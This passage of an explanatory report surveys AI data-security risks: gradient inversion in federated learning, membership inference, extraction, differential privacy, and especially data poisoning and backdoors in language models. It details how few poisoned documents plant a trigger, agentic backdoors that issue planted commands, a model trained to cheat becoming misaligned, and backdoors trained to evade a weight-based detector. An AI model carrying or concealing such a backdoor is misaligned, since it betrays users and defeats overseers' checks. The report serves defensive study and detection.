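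**Redaction.** A program can search records for keys and mask them before the records are shared. Many API keys are fairly easy to find because they have a recognisable prefix or length, but a password in an ordinary sentence looks like any other word. Even a few missed keys can give an attacker access. The exposed API credentials belonged to fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers, and they were enough to get the attacker into its internal tools. Before sending its transcripts to Fireworks, Notion could probably have run the search that later found keys in them. Redaction would not have helped Uber much, assuming the supplier's job was to read the licences.

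**Retention limits.** Deleting session records after 90 days would have removed most of what the attacker took from Cursor's bucket. Notion's case shows the risk of relying on a promise to delete data. A contract or a legal duty can require deletion, but the customer still has to make sure it happens, for example by giving the supplier access to storage that the customer controls and empties.

With **customer-held encryption keys**, the customer encrypts the data and controls the decryption key, which the supplier must ask to use. The customer can refuse any request and has a log of them all. In many arrangements, though, the storage service automatically decrypts files for anyone with valid credentials, which Uber's attacker had. Notion could have benefited more than Uber, because withdrawing the key as soon as the sorting was finished could have made any encrypted copies left at Fireworks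 unreadable. Unencrypted working copies would still have been exposed.

### Confidential computing

Encryption usually protects data in storage and in transit between computers. But a processor must normally hold data unencrypted in memory to work on it, and anyone who controls the machine may be able to read it there. Confidential computing reduces this exposure with special processors that create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, and encrypt its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The program in that area can use the data, but the cloud provider's software and administrators cannot read it. Some graphics processors used for AI offer similar protection.

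The customer also has to know which program is running in the protected area, which it checks through remote attestation. When the program starts, the processor computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it approved. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts its data.

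The second Fireworks incident, in which an intruder came through the cloud provider, resembles the situation this technology is meant for. The intruder's program would have had a different hash, so a customer that required attestation would not have released its key to it. However, the intruder reached development machines, where engineers change the software constantly. A customer can hardly approve every version, and engineers may keep unencrypted copies of data there for testing.

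Confidential computing would not have helped Uber or protected Cursor's bucket, because in both cases the attacker read stored files with valid credentials. It also does not make an approved program safe, because a program that writes every chat to an ordinary log can still pass attestation. Researchers have extracted secrets from several of the processors used for confidential computing by attaching equipment to the memory, so the customer still has to trust whoever can physically reach the machine.

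## Federated learning and what a model update reveals

Suppose six hospitals want to train a language model on their radiology reports. None has enough reports to train a good model alone, and none wants to give its reports to a supplier that criminals might break into, as they did at Fireworks. With federated learning, the hospitals keep their reports and exchange only model updates. But each hospital computes its update from its reports, and the update sometimes contains enough information to reconstruct them.

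### One round of training

A central server coordinates the work. Each round has five steps:

1. The server sends every hospital the current model.
2. Each hospital runs the model on a batch of its own records and calculates the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse.
3. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for every weight in the model, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly.
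4. The hospital either sends this gradient to the server, or uses it to adjust its own copy of the model, continues with more batches and sends the total change.
5. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round.

*SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on federated learning, uses the usual names for the two options in step 4: FedSGD for sending a single gradient, and FedAvg for sending the result of several training steps. A single gradient is much easier to turn back into data than the result of several steps.

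### Recovering a record by division

Many simple networks begin with a layer that computes z = Wx + b. Here x is the record, written as a list of numbers, W holds the weights, and b is a constant called the bias. Let d be the gradient of the loss with respect to z. Because b is simply added to z, its gradient is also d. Each weight multiplies one number in the record, so the gradient for that weight is d times that number:

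gradient for b = d

gradient for W = d × x

The server receives the gradients for the weights and the bias, and can divide each weight gradient by the bias gradient. Suppose a patient's record has two measurements, x = (3, 5), and the bias gradient is d = 0.2. The weight gradients are then 0.6 and 1.0. Dividing gives 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 and 1.0 / 0.2 = 5, which is the patient's exact record.

If the batch contains a second record, say (1, 9) with d = 0.3, its gradients add to those of the first. The weight gradients are now 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 and 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.7, and the bias gradient is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (1.8, 7.4), a mixture that matches neither patient.

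A real layer has many units, or neurons, each with its own weights and bias. In a common design, a neuron whose z is negative outputs zero and adds nothing to the gradient. Some neurons therefore respond to only one record in the batch, and for those the division is exact again. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) describes how each recovered record can expose more. Once the server has recovered (3, 5) from one neuron, it can use its own copy of the model to work out what that record contributed to the others. Subtracting 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2 from the sums above leaves 0.3, 2.7 and 0.3, and dividing the first two by the third gives the second record, (1, 9).

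### Reconstruction experiments

Reconstructing data from gradients is called gradient inversion. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) recovered images pixel for pixel and text token for token from gradients, which people had long assumed were safe to share. Their method starts with random data, calculates the gradient those data would produce, and adjusts the data until that gradient matches the real one. In 2020 Jonas Geiping and colleagues changed the method to compare the gradients' directions and to favour images in which neighbouring pixels are similar, as they are in most photographs.

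Recent attacks work on larger batches. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested a passive server, one that follows the rules and only examines what it receives. From a single gradient, it recovered 94.7% of a batch of 128 photographs but only 17.5% of a batch of 256, because fewer neurons respond to just one record in larger batches. On a table of smartphone activity data, which is more like a patient database, it recovered a whole batch of 64 and just under half of a batch of 128. The network had only two layers and was untrained. The attack recovered unusual images first, so hospital patients with unusual measurements might be the most exposed.

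Text can also be recovered from model updates. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) attacked Gemma-3-4B, a Google language model with about four billion weights, again with a passive server. They used batches of one to eight Wikipedia passages, each 16 text tokens long, and the recovered tokens overlapped with the originals by 92–99%. *SOMP* (2026) reports recovery from batches of up to 16 on two older models and finds that larger batches hinder the attack more than longer texts do.

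The closest experiment to the hospital case is by Parampottupadam, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports*. They divided public, anonymised medical reports among six simulated clients, which trained a small language model on passages of 32 tokens. The server recovered 31–44% of the passages exactly. Larger batches reduced recovery surprisingly little. In one set of discharge summaries, the rate fell from 42.1% with 64 passages per batch to 37.3% with 256.

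The server, however, was malicious. Before sending out the model, it had inserted an extra layer designed to keep the records separate in the gradient, and the clients had no defences. Parampottupadam and colleagues present their figures as a worst case and expect much lower rates in a properly defended system.

### Reasons for doubt

Researchers have questioned such experiments almost from the start. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks depended on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) concluded that earlier work had "likely exaggerated" the risks, since real participants use larger batches and train for longer before sending an update.

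Du and colleagues tested how longer training affects two attacks, using batches of four or eight tiny images. The attacks recovered the images well after one training step, but the results were nearly unrecognisable after four. A hospital with thousands of records would take far more than four steps per round.

*A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (2026) gives the formula behind this. If a hospital takes T steps, the server sees

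w₀ − w_T = η × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{T−1})

where w₀ and w_T are the weights before and after, η is the step size and each g is the gradient at one step. Each gradient depends on the weights at that moment, and the server never sees the weights in between. An attack that treats the total as one gradient is therefore working from the wrong equation, and the error grows with T.

Du and colleagues also found that the attacks worked only early in training, before the model had learned much, and lost the details that make an image private. The attacks could restore the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and printed numbers and text disappeared. Rounding the gradients, which many systems already do to save bandwidth, was enough to defeat the attacks.

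Malicious servers also risk being discovered. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check that participants can run on a model before training, and argues that such checks remove the serious threat to practical systems. In the radiology experiment, the inserted layer made the model about 1.4% larger, so a hospital could have noticed it by comparing the model's size with that of the published version. But Parampottupadam and colleagues point out that no current production framework requires this check.

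Some of these objections don't apply to newer attacks. Du and colleagues studied attacks that reconstruct images by matching gradients through trial and error, whereas Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover records exactly, and Kalikman and colleagues recover text. Both newer attacks still rely on a single training step. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested two to eight steps on small images, and one of its attacks improved as the number of steps grew. More local training therefore makes reconstruction harder but doesn't reliably prevent it. Hospitals that train for many steps and check the model probably face a low risk of reconstruction, but the risk is much higher if they send single gradients from small batches.

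### Membership inference

After training, every hospital has the finished model, and so does anyone they share it with. Anyone who has the model can use membership inference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the model was trained only on records of an addiction clinic's patients, learning that a person's record was included reveals that they were treated there.

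The attack works because training a model on a text usually makes the model slightly better at predicting it. Some texts are easy to predict anyway, so the best attacks compare the model with a reference model that was not trained on the text.

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last stage of training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, and added one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, chosen by coin flip. The original model, trained on the same data without the added documents, gave them an almost ideal reference for comparison. Even so, when the threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of the documents left out, the standard attack identified only 3.8% of those that appeared once in the training data. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text raised this to 31.4%.

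The 3.8% rate is even less useful to an attacker when few of the people checked are in the training data. At these rates, an attacker who checks 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data, would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag 99.

Membership inference attacks also had limited success in other studies. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models and measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing. AUC stayed below 0.7 when models were trained on their data once, as is common in pretraining. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tested several attacks on models of up to 2.8 billion weights, and none had an AUC significantly above 0.5.

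Hospitals should be careful about relying on these results, because they would probably train on the same small collection several times. In one of Hayes and colleagues' tests, showing a model half the data twice raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. Banaei and colleagues could detect most documents once the model had seen them four to eight times. A whole collection is also much easier to detect than a single document. With 13 matched pairs, they had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on the group, even after one exposure. An outsider might therefore learn that a hospital took part without being able to identify any patient.

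### Extracting training text

A finished model can also repeat parts of its training data. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checking whether it continues with the next 50. *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025), from the data protection supervisor of the EU institutions (EDPS), lists the disclosure of personal data from training in a system's output as a security risk.

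A model's output can match its training data without memorisation, because a good model can guess common phrases. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, compared Wikipedia passages from a model's training data with newer ones it could not have seen. The model correctly completed the next ten tokens in 7.5% of the old passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives. Longer matching passages are better evidence of memorisation.

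*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested how often three open models repeat training text in ordinary use. When the prompts were natural sentences, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of at least 50 tokens from a training document. When the prompts were the openings of training documents, the rate was 0.14–0.52%. The models often repeated as much training text with no prompt, but most of it was software licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. A hospital's standard phrases are therefore more likely to reappear than a detail from one patient's report.

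Copied passages can be long even when copying is rare. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered book text from four commercial models, although most of their tests yielded a tenth of a book or less.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the hospitals' updates without seeing any of them individually. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. In this example with three hospitals, A and B agree on 50, A and C on 20, and B and C on 30:

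| Hospital | Real update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +50 +20 | 74 |
| B | 7 | −50 +30 | −13 |
| C | 1 | −20 −30 | −49 |
| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The masks cancel out, so the server gets the correct total. Real systems choose masks from such a large range that the number a hospital sends reveals practically nothing about its update.

Combining the updates also makes inversion harder. If six hospitals each send a gradient from 64 records, the sum is equivalent to one batch of 384. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's photograph tests, a passive server recovered less than 10% of batches of about that size, but a malicious one recovered about 80% of a batch of 400. *ARES* (2026) mentions an earlier attack, LOKI, aimed specifically at systems with secure aggregation. The masks also fail to protect a hospital if all the others cooperate with the server, since they can subtract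 their own updates from the total. The finished model is the same with or without masks, so secure aggregation doesn't prevent membership inference or extraction from it.

Hiding the updates also weakens security. A server that receives each update separately can compare them and reject one that differs greatly from the rest. With secure aggregation, it receives only the total, so a dishonest hospital, or an intruder in its systems, can poison the shared model with less risk of discovery. If hospital C sent 100 instead of 1, the total would look strange, but the server could not tell which hospital was responsible. Hospitals can attach a cryptographic proof that their update lies within an agreed range, which prevents huge updates but not small harmful ones.

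### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. The training program caps the size of each record's gradient and then adds random noise. In the example above, noise that changed 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.05 would make the division return 14 instead of 3.

The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

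P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how far the probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 lets them differ by a factor of up to e, or about 2.72. A result with a 1% chance without a patient's record can have at most a 2.7% chance with it. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 1.1%. At ε = 8 the factor is nearly 3,000, so the formula sets no useful limit on the chance of that result, although the actual leak may be small.

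The same limit applies to membership inference. If an attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members, then at ε = 1 it can correctly flag at most 2.7% of members. This guarantee covers a single record, so a patient with ten reports in the training data has weaker protection unless the hospitals cap the combined influence of all ten and count them as one record.

More noise gives more privacy but eventually damages the model. Kalikman and colleagues measured both effects on Gemma-3-4B. Their attack recovered less text as the noise increased, especially from larger batches:

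| Passages in the batch | Overlap without noise | Noise of 0.0001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 49.6% | 38.1% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 42.2% | 27.8% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 27.8% | 19.4% |

They also trained the model to answer multiple-choice questions about invented texts, adding different amounts of noise. Its accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01, then fell towards the 25% expected from guessing as the noise approached 1. The strongest noise in the attack tests was 0.001, so the hospitals could perhaps add ten times as much with little loss of accuracy. A given noise level does not correspond to a fixed ε, because ε also depends on the cap and the number of training steps.

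Huang and colleagues likewise found that a suitable combination of defences weakened the attacks of 2021 with a minor loss of accuracy. A medical model might lose more accuracy on rare diseases, because noise obscures a few dozen records more easily than thousands. The hospitals would have to measure accuracy for those patients separately, since an average over all patients could hide the loss.

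## Model training and the number of poisoned documents it takes

An attacker who gets text into a training corpus still needs enough of it to change the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the success of a simple backdoor attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the corpus, and that 250 documents were enough for every model they trained. Researchers used to state the required amount as a share, often 0.1%, which implied that large models were well protected, because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is 260 million tokens, a lot for anyone to plant.

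### 250 documents at every size

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights (also called parameters). They trained each size on a standard corpus of about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions, and ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

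Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes normally until the trigger appears, then produces gibberish. An attacker could use this to make a chatbot useless on some subject, but the researchers chose it mainly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be measured until the model has learned to refuse them.

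Their measure was perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every token has a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as though the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Fluent text has low perplexity, and random tokens have very high perplexity. Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the two sets. A rise in perplexity of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. They tested nothing in between, so the threshold could be well below 250.

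The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They resumed training from a partly trained copy and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share.

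The rule does not hold for every attack. In *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be fond of a particular politician, country or religion in general, without a trigger. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, so the effect seemed to depend on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. A reader's comment on their post offers an explanation that fits both results. Clean text almost never contains a rare trigger, so training on it does not teach the model to behave normally after one. Training on clean text does, however, constantly counteract a change in the model's general opinions.

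### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning takes fewer poisoned examples still. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

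success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a dataset of 1,000 and 49% for one of 100,000. Adding three or four more poisoned examples to the larger dataset makes up the difference. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data, so it is best not to use this one outside the range they tested.

The language-switching attack also worked on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar number for models of up to 8 billion weights. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time.

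For the developer of the hiring tool, this is probably a greater worry than web pages. A dishonest employee of the contractor that marks the CVs could change 90 of them without having to get past a crawler or a filter.

### What later training does to a backdoor

When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, continued training on clean data brought the attack's success rate close to zero after 100,000 examples. Pythia's pretraining backdoor faded more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so most of the loss came early. Strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the backdoor soon after poisoning, but they rarely did after more clean training. Souly and colleagues point out that this favours an attacker who poisons early, because a tester is less likely to find the backdoor by accident.

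Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour works much faster. Training on 50 to 100 examples of German questions answered in English made the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor much weaker. However, a developer can only write such examples after guessing what the backdoor does. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* reports a more hopeful result, because the clean training that deactivated the refusal backdoor used ordinary safety data. The method was preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one of which people prefer.

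Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments enter a corpus, also trained models on such comments. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion weights and were trained on about 40 tokens per weight. The planted comments praised one brand over a rival, for example Citroën over Renault. To test a model, the researchers checked which of two sentences, identical except for swapped brand names, it assigned a higher probability. A clean model chose the attacker's brand slightly more than half the time. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, when 0.001% or 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned, before and after clean instruction tuning, which turns a pretrained (base) model into an assistant.

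| Weights | Base model, 0.001% | Base model, 0.1% | After tuning, 0.001% | After tuning, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

At the higher rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift after tuning and the largest about 14%. The poisoned documents in these runs imitated chat transcripts, which are easy to filter out. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, so that the poison looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest base model shifted almost as much (18.2 points), but none of the shift remained after tuning.

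The base-model results are consistent with the idea that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. At a poison rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 11.1 points, although its training data contained eleven times as much text. This evidence is only suggestive, because the match is looser elsewhere in the data and the two models also differ in size.

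Tuning on clean data can bring out a backdoor that has a trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a user's computer. They gave each agent 32 attempts per prompt and counted a success if it issued the planted command at least once. With a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests, the success rate was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion weights, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. With a rare string hidden in other text as the trigger, the rate was only about 10% for the largest model. Instruction tuning brought the backdoor out because the base models had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

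That experiment used around half a million poisoned documents, far more than Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with the rare trigger, and the largest model issued the command for 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. A more complicated behaviour that must also survive tuning therefore seems to need more poison. But the 1.4% comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as many documents scored 0.8%, so neither figure is precise.

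### From documents to comments

The earlier figure of about 190,000 pages for a backdoor is based on an inclusion probability of 0.13% and the assumption that one comment is equivalent to one of the documents that Souly and colleagues planted. But the comments averaged only about 50 tokens, so it takes about 34 of them to match the length of one 1,680-token document.

The requirement can instead be stated in tokens. At the lowest rate Graf and colleagues tested, 0.001% of the 52 billion tokens that their largest model read, an attacker needs 520,000 poisoned tokens. That is about 10,000 comments, or attempts on 8 million pages:

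| Target | Poisoned tokens | Comments in the corpus | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 comments | 12,500 | 250 | 190,000 |
| As many tokens as in 250 of Souly's documents | 420,000 | 8,400 | 6.5 million |
| 0.001% of 52 billion tokens | 520,000 | 10,400 | 8 million |
| 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens | 100 million | 2 million | 1.5 billion |

All four rows are based on an attacker who picks pages at random and has the same chance of success on each attempt. Since most pages have no comments, 8 million attempts would produce only about 270,000 posted comments. The token-based rows also rely on the untested assumption that a model learns as much from a comment inside a long page as from the separate examples used in the experiments. Graf and colleagues reused 40 short texts per brand pair, so if an attacker did the same, each text would appear about 260 times. A filter would catch this repetition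 by comparing individual comments, but not by comparing whole pages.

The first and third rows differ by a factor of about 40, mainly because "250 documents" does not account for the documents' length. For a gibberish backdoor, the true figure could well lie between the first two rows. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same training batch, and suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in enough separate steps. If so, many short comments could have more effect than their token count implies. The 8 million pages were used in a different attack, which had a modest effect, shifting the base model by 11 points and the finished one by 2. They are not a minimum either, since a lower rate might also have had some effect.

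For a large developer, the difference between the last two rows matters more. If a planted preference depends on the number of poisoned tokens, 8 million pages might be enough for a corpus of any size. If it depends on their share of the corpus, as in the experiments of Draganov and colleagues, poisoning a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would take 1.5 billion pages, and comment spam on that scale would be easy to notice.

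### Clean data can strengthen a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data made a backdoor work, although developers might expect it to dilute the poison or at worst have no effect. They told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the normal model had written for other users. This model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps did not produce the backdoor.

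Their explanation is that the poisoned data always combine the name with the task of writing numbers. Training can attribute the German to either, and it favours the task, which doesn't come up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple statistical model:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

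L is the fraction of the trait that appears with the trigger, and n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. q is the similarity of the clean data to the poisoned data, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, during training. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data. It rises to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean examples but stays at 0.03 if the clean examples are unrelated. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% does not confirm the model.

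The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on 970 examples of cheating on tasks, all with a system prompt that told it to cheat. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When they replaced four-fifths of the examples with honest ones under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%, even though the model was trained on fewer examples of cheating.

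This can be reconciled with the finding that clean training weakens a backdoor, because Souly and colleagues added their clean data after the poison, whereas Clarke and colleagues mixed the two. In the Llama experiments, every poisoned request also had a counterpart that lacked the trigger and ended in a refusal. Clarke and colleagues describe this kind of contrast, and it may help explain why so few examples were enough.

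A developer who checks a purchased dataset by training a model on it alone might find nothing wrong, and should test the full training mixture. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned.

Clarke and colleagues worked with small models and mostly used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Clean data could not entirely replace poisoned data, since the German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

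### Finding a backdoor in a finished model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that looks for the trigger without knowing what the backdoor does. It relies on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned data. When the scanner gives a model only the special markers that normally open a chat, the model often responds with fragments of its training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then tests strings from those fragments for signs of a trigger, which tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make the output almost fixed, and work even when part of it is missing.

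According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarm on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would raise no false alarm on 13 of them about one time in twenty. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner needs access to the weights, so a customer who can only send questions to a model can't use it.

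It also works best when the trigger is a fixed string. *Lethe* (2025) lists other kinds of trigger, including several strings that must appear together, a topic, and a writing style. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), the trigger was any expression of obsession with a fictional world. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model to see whether the backdoor would leak. Only one text was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

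The scanner's third sign is not universal either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors, but one poisoned Llama model in Souly and colleagues' experiments behaved normally for 93% of near-triggers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted original model from those of the fine-tuned version and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with those for several clean fine-tuned versions, since any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. In all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, the token that stood out most was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained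 eight backdoored models to keep this measure low. The method found no trigger in any of them, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

Hiding a backdoor this way requires control of the training run, which someone who only posts comments does not have. Mathematicians have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even with full access to the weights, but Khilar notes that those proofs also assume an attacker who constructs the weights. Backdoors are therefore harder to detect in a model from a dishonest supplier than in an honestly trained model with poisoned data. Khilar's method is little help with poisoned pretraining, because there is no clean original model to subtract.

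Another approach is to watch for the behaviour while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity when a backdoor is about to act. In controlled tests their AUC was above 0.99, and some were trained without examples of the trigger.

### Removing it

Retraining without the poison depends on finding it, and searching the corpus for the trigger may not be enough. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned a secret response to a secret prompt from fewer than 0.005% of its training tokens, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the corpus.

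Developers can also try to repair the finished model. One method removes the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor. Another, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to behave well anyway. In tests, this improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger. But finding the part of a model that detects the trigger may not be enough to stop the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that made models of 1 and 8 billion weights switch language. Some internal features detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the response, while suppressing others did stop the language switch.

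Researchers can test whether a repair worked because they planted the backdoor and know its trigger, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that test. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend restricting what an agent may do and checking risky commands before they run, measures that help regardless of the trigger.

### Larger models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained had 13 billion weights and used 260 billion tokens of training text. The best current models are much larger, and their developers publish little about the training data. Across the experiments, increasing the training text from 6 to 260 billion tokens, a factor of 43, had almost no effect on the number of poisoned documents needed. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens would be 38 times larger than the largest one tested. The trend could continue to that size, but the experiments cover only about half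 the range from 6 billion to 10 trillion tokens on a logarithmic scale.

Other evidence suggests that model size offers little protection by itself. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights on partly poisoned data, and the larger models learned harmful behaviour more readily. The command backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents also grew stronger with size, although only up to 4 billion weights.

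The best reason to doubt that this result applies to finished chatbots is the training that follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through it, and the preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded most in their larger models. Commercial developers' post-training is longer and more varied than anything in these studies. It could easily remove a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, or it could leave the backdoor in place because the trigger never appears during training. The 250-document result is therefore good evidence of how few poisoned documents a model needs in pretraining to learn a simple backdoor, but much weaker evidence of what remains in a finished chatbot.

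## Training software, suppliers and the LiteLLM compromise

Attackers can get into an AI system more quickly through the software used to build and run it than by poisoning its data, because the software's code can run as soon as somebody installs it. In March 2026 criminals published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free library that lets a program use many companies' language models through one interface. They got the means to do this from Trivy, a free tool that searches software for known vulnerabilities.

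### Registries and build pipelines

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They download ready-made packages from a registry, an online collection of free software. PyPI is the main registry for Python, the language most AI software is written in. A package's owner uses a token to upload a new version, and anyone can install it minutes later.

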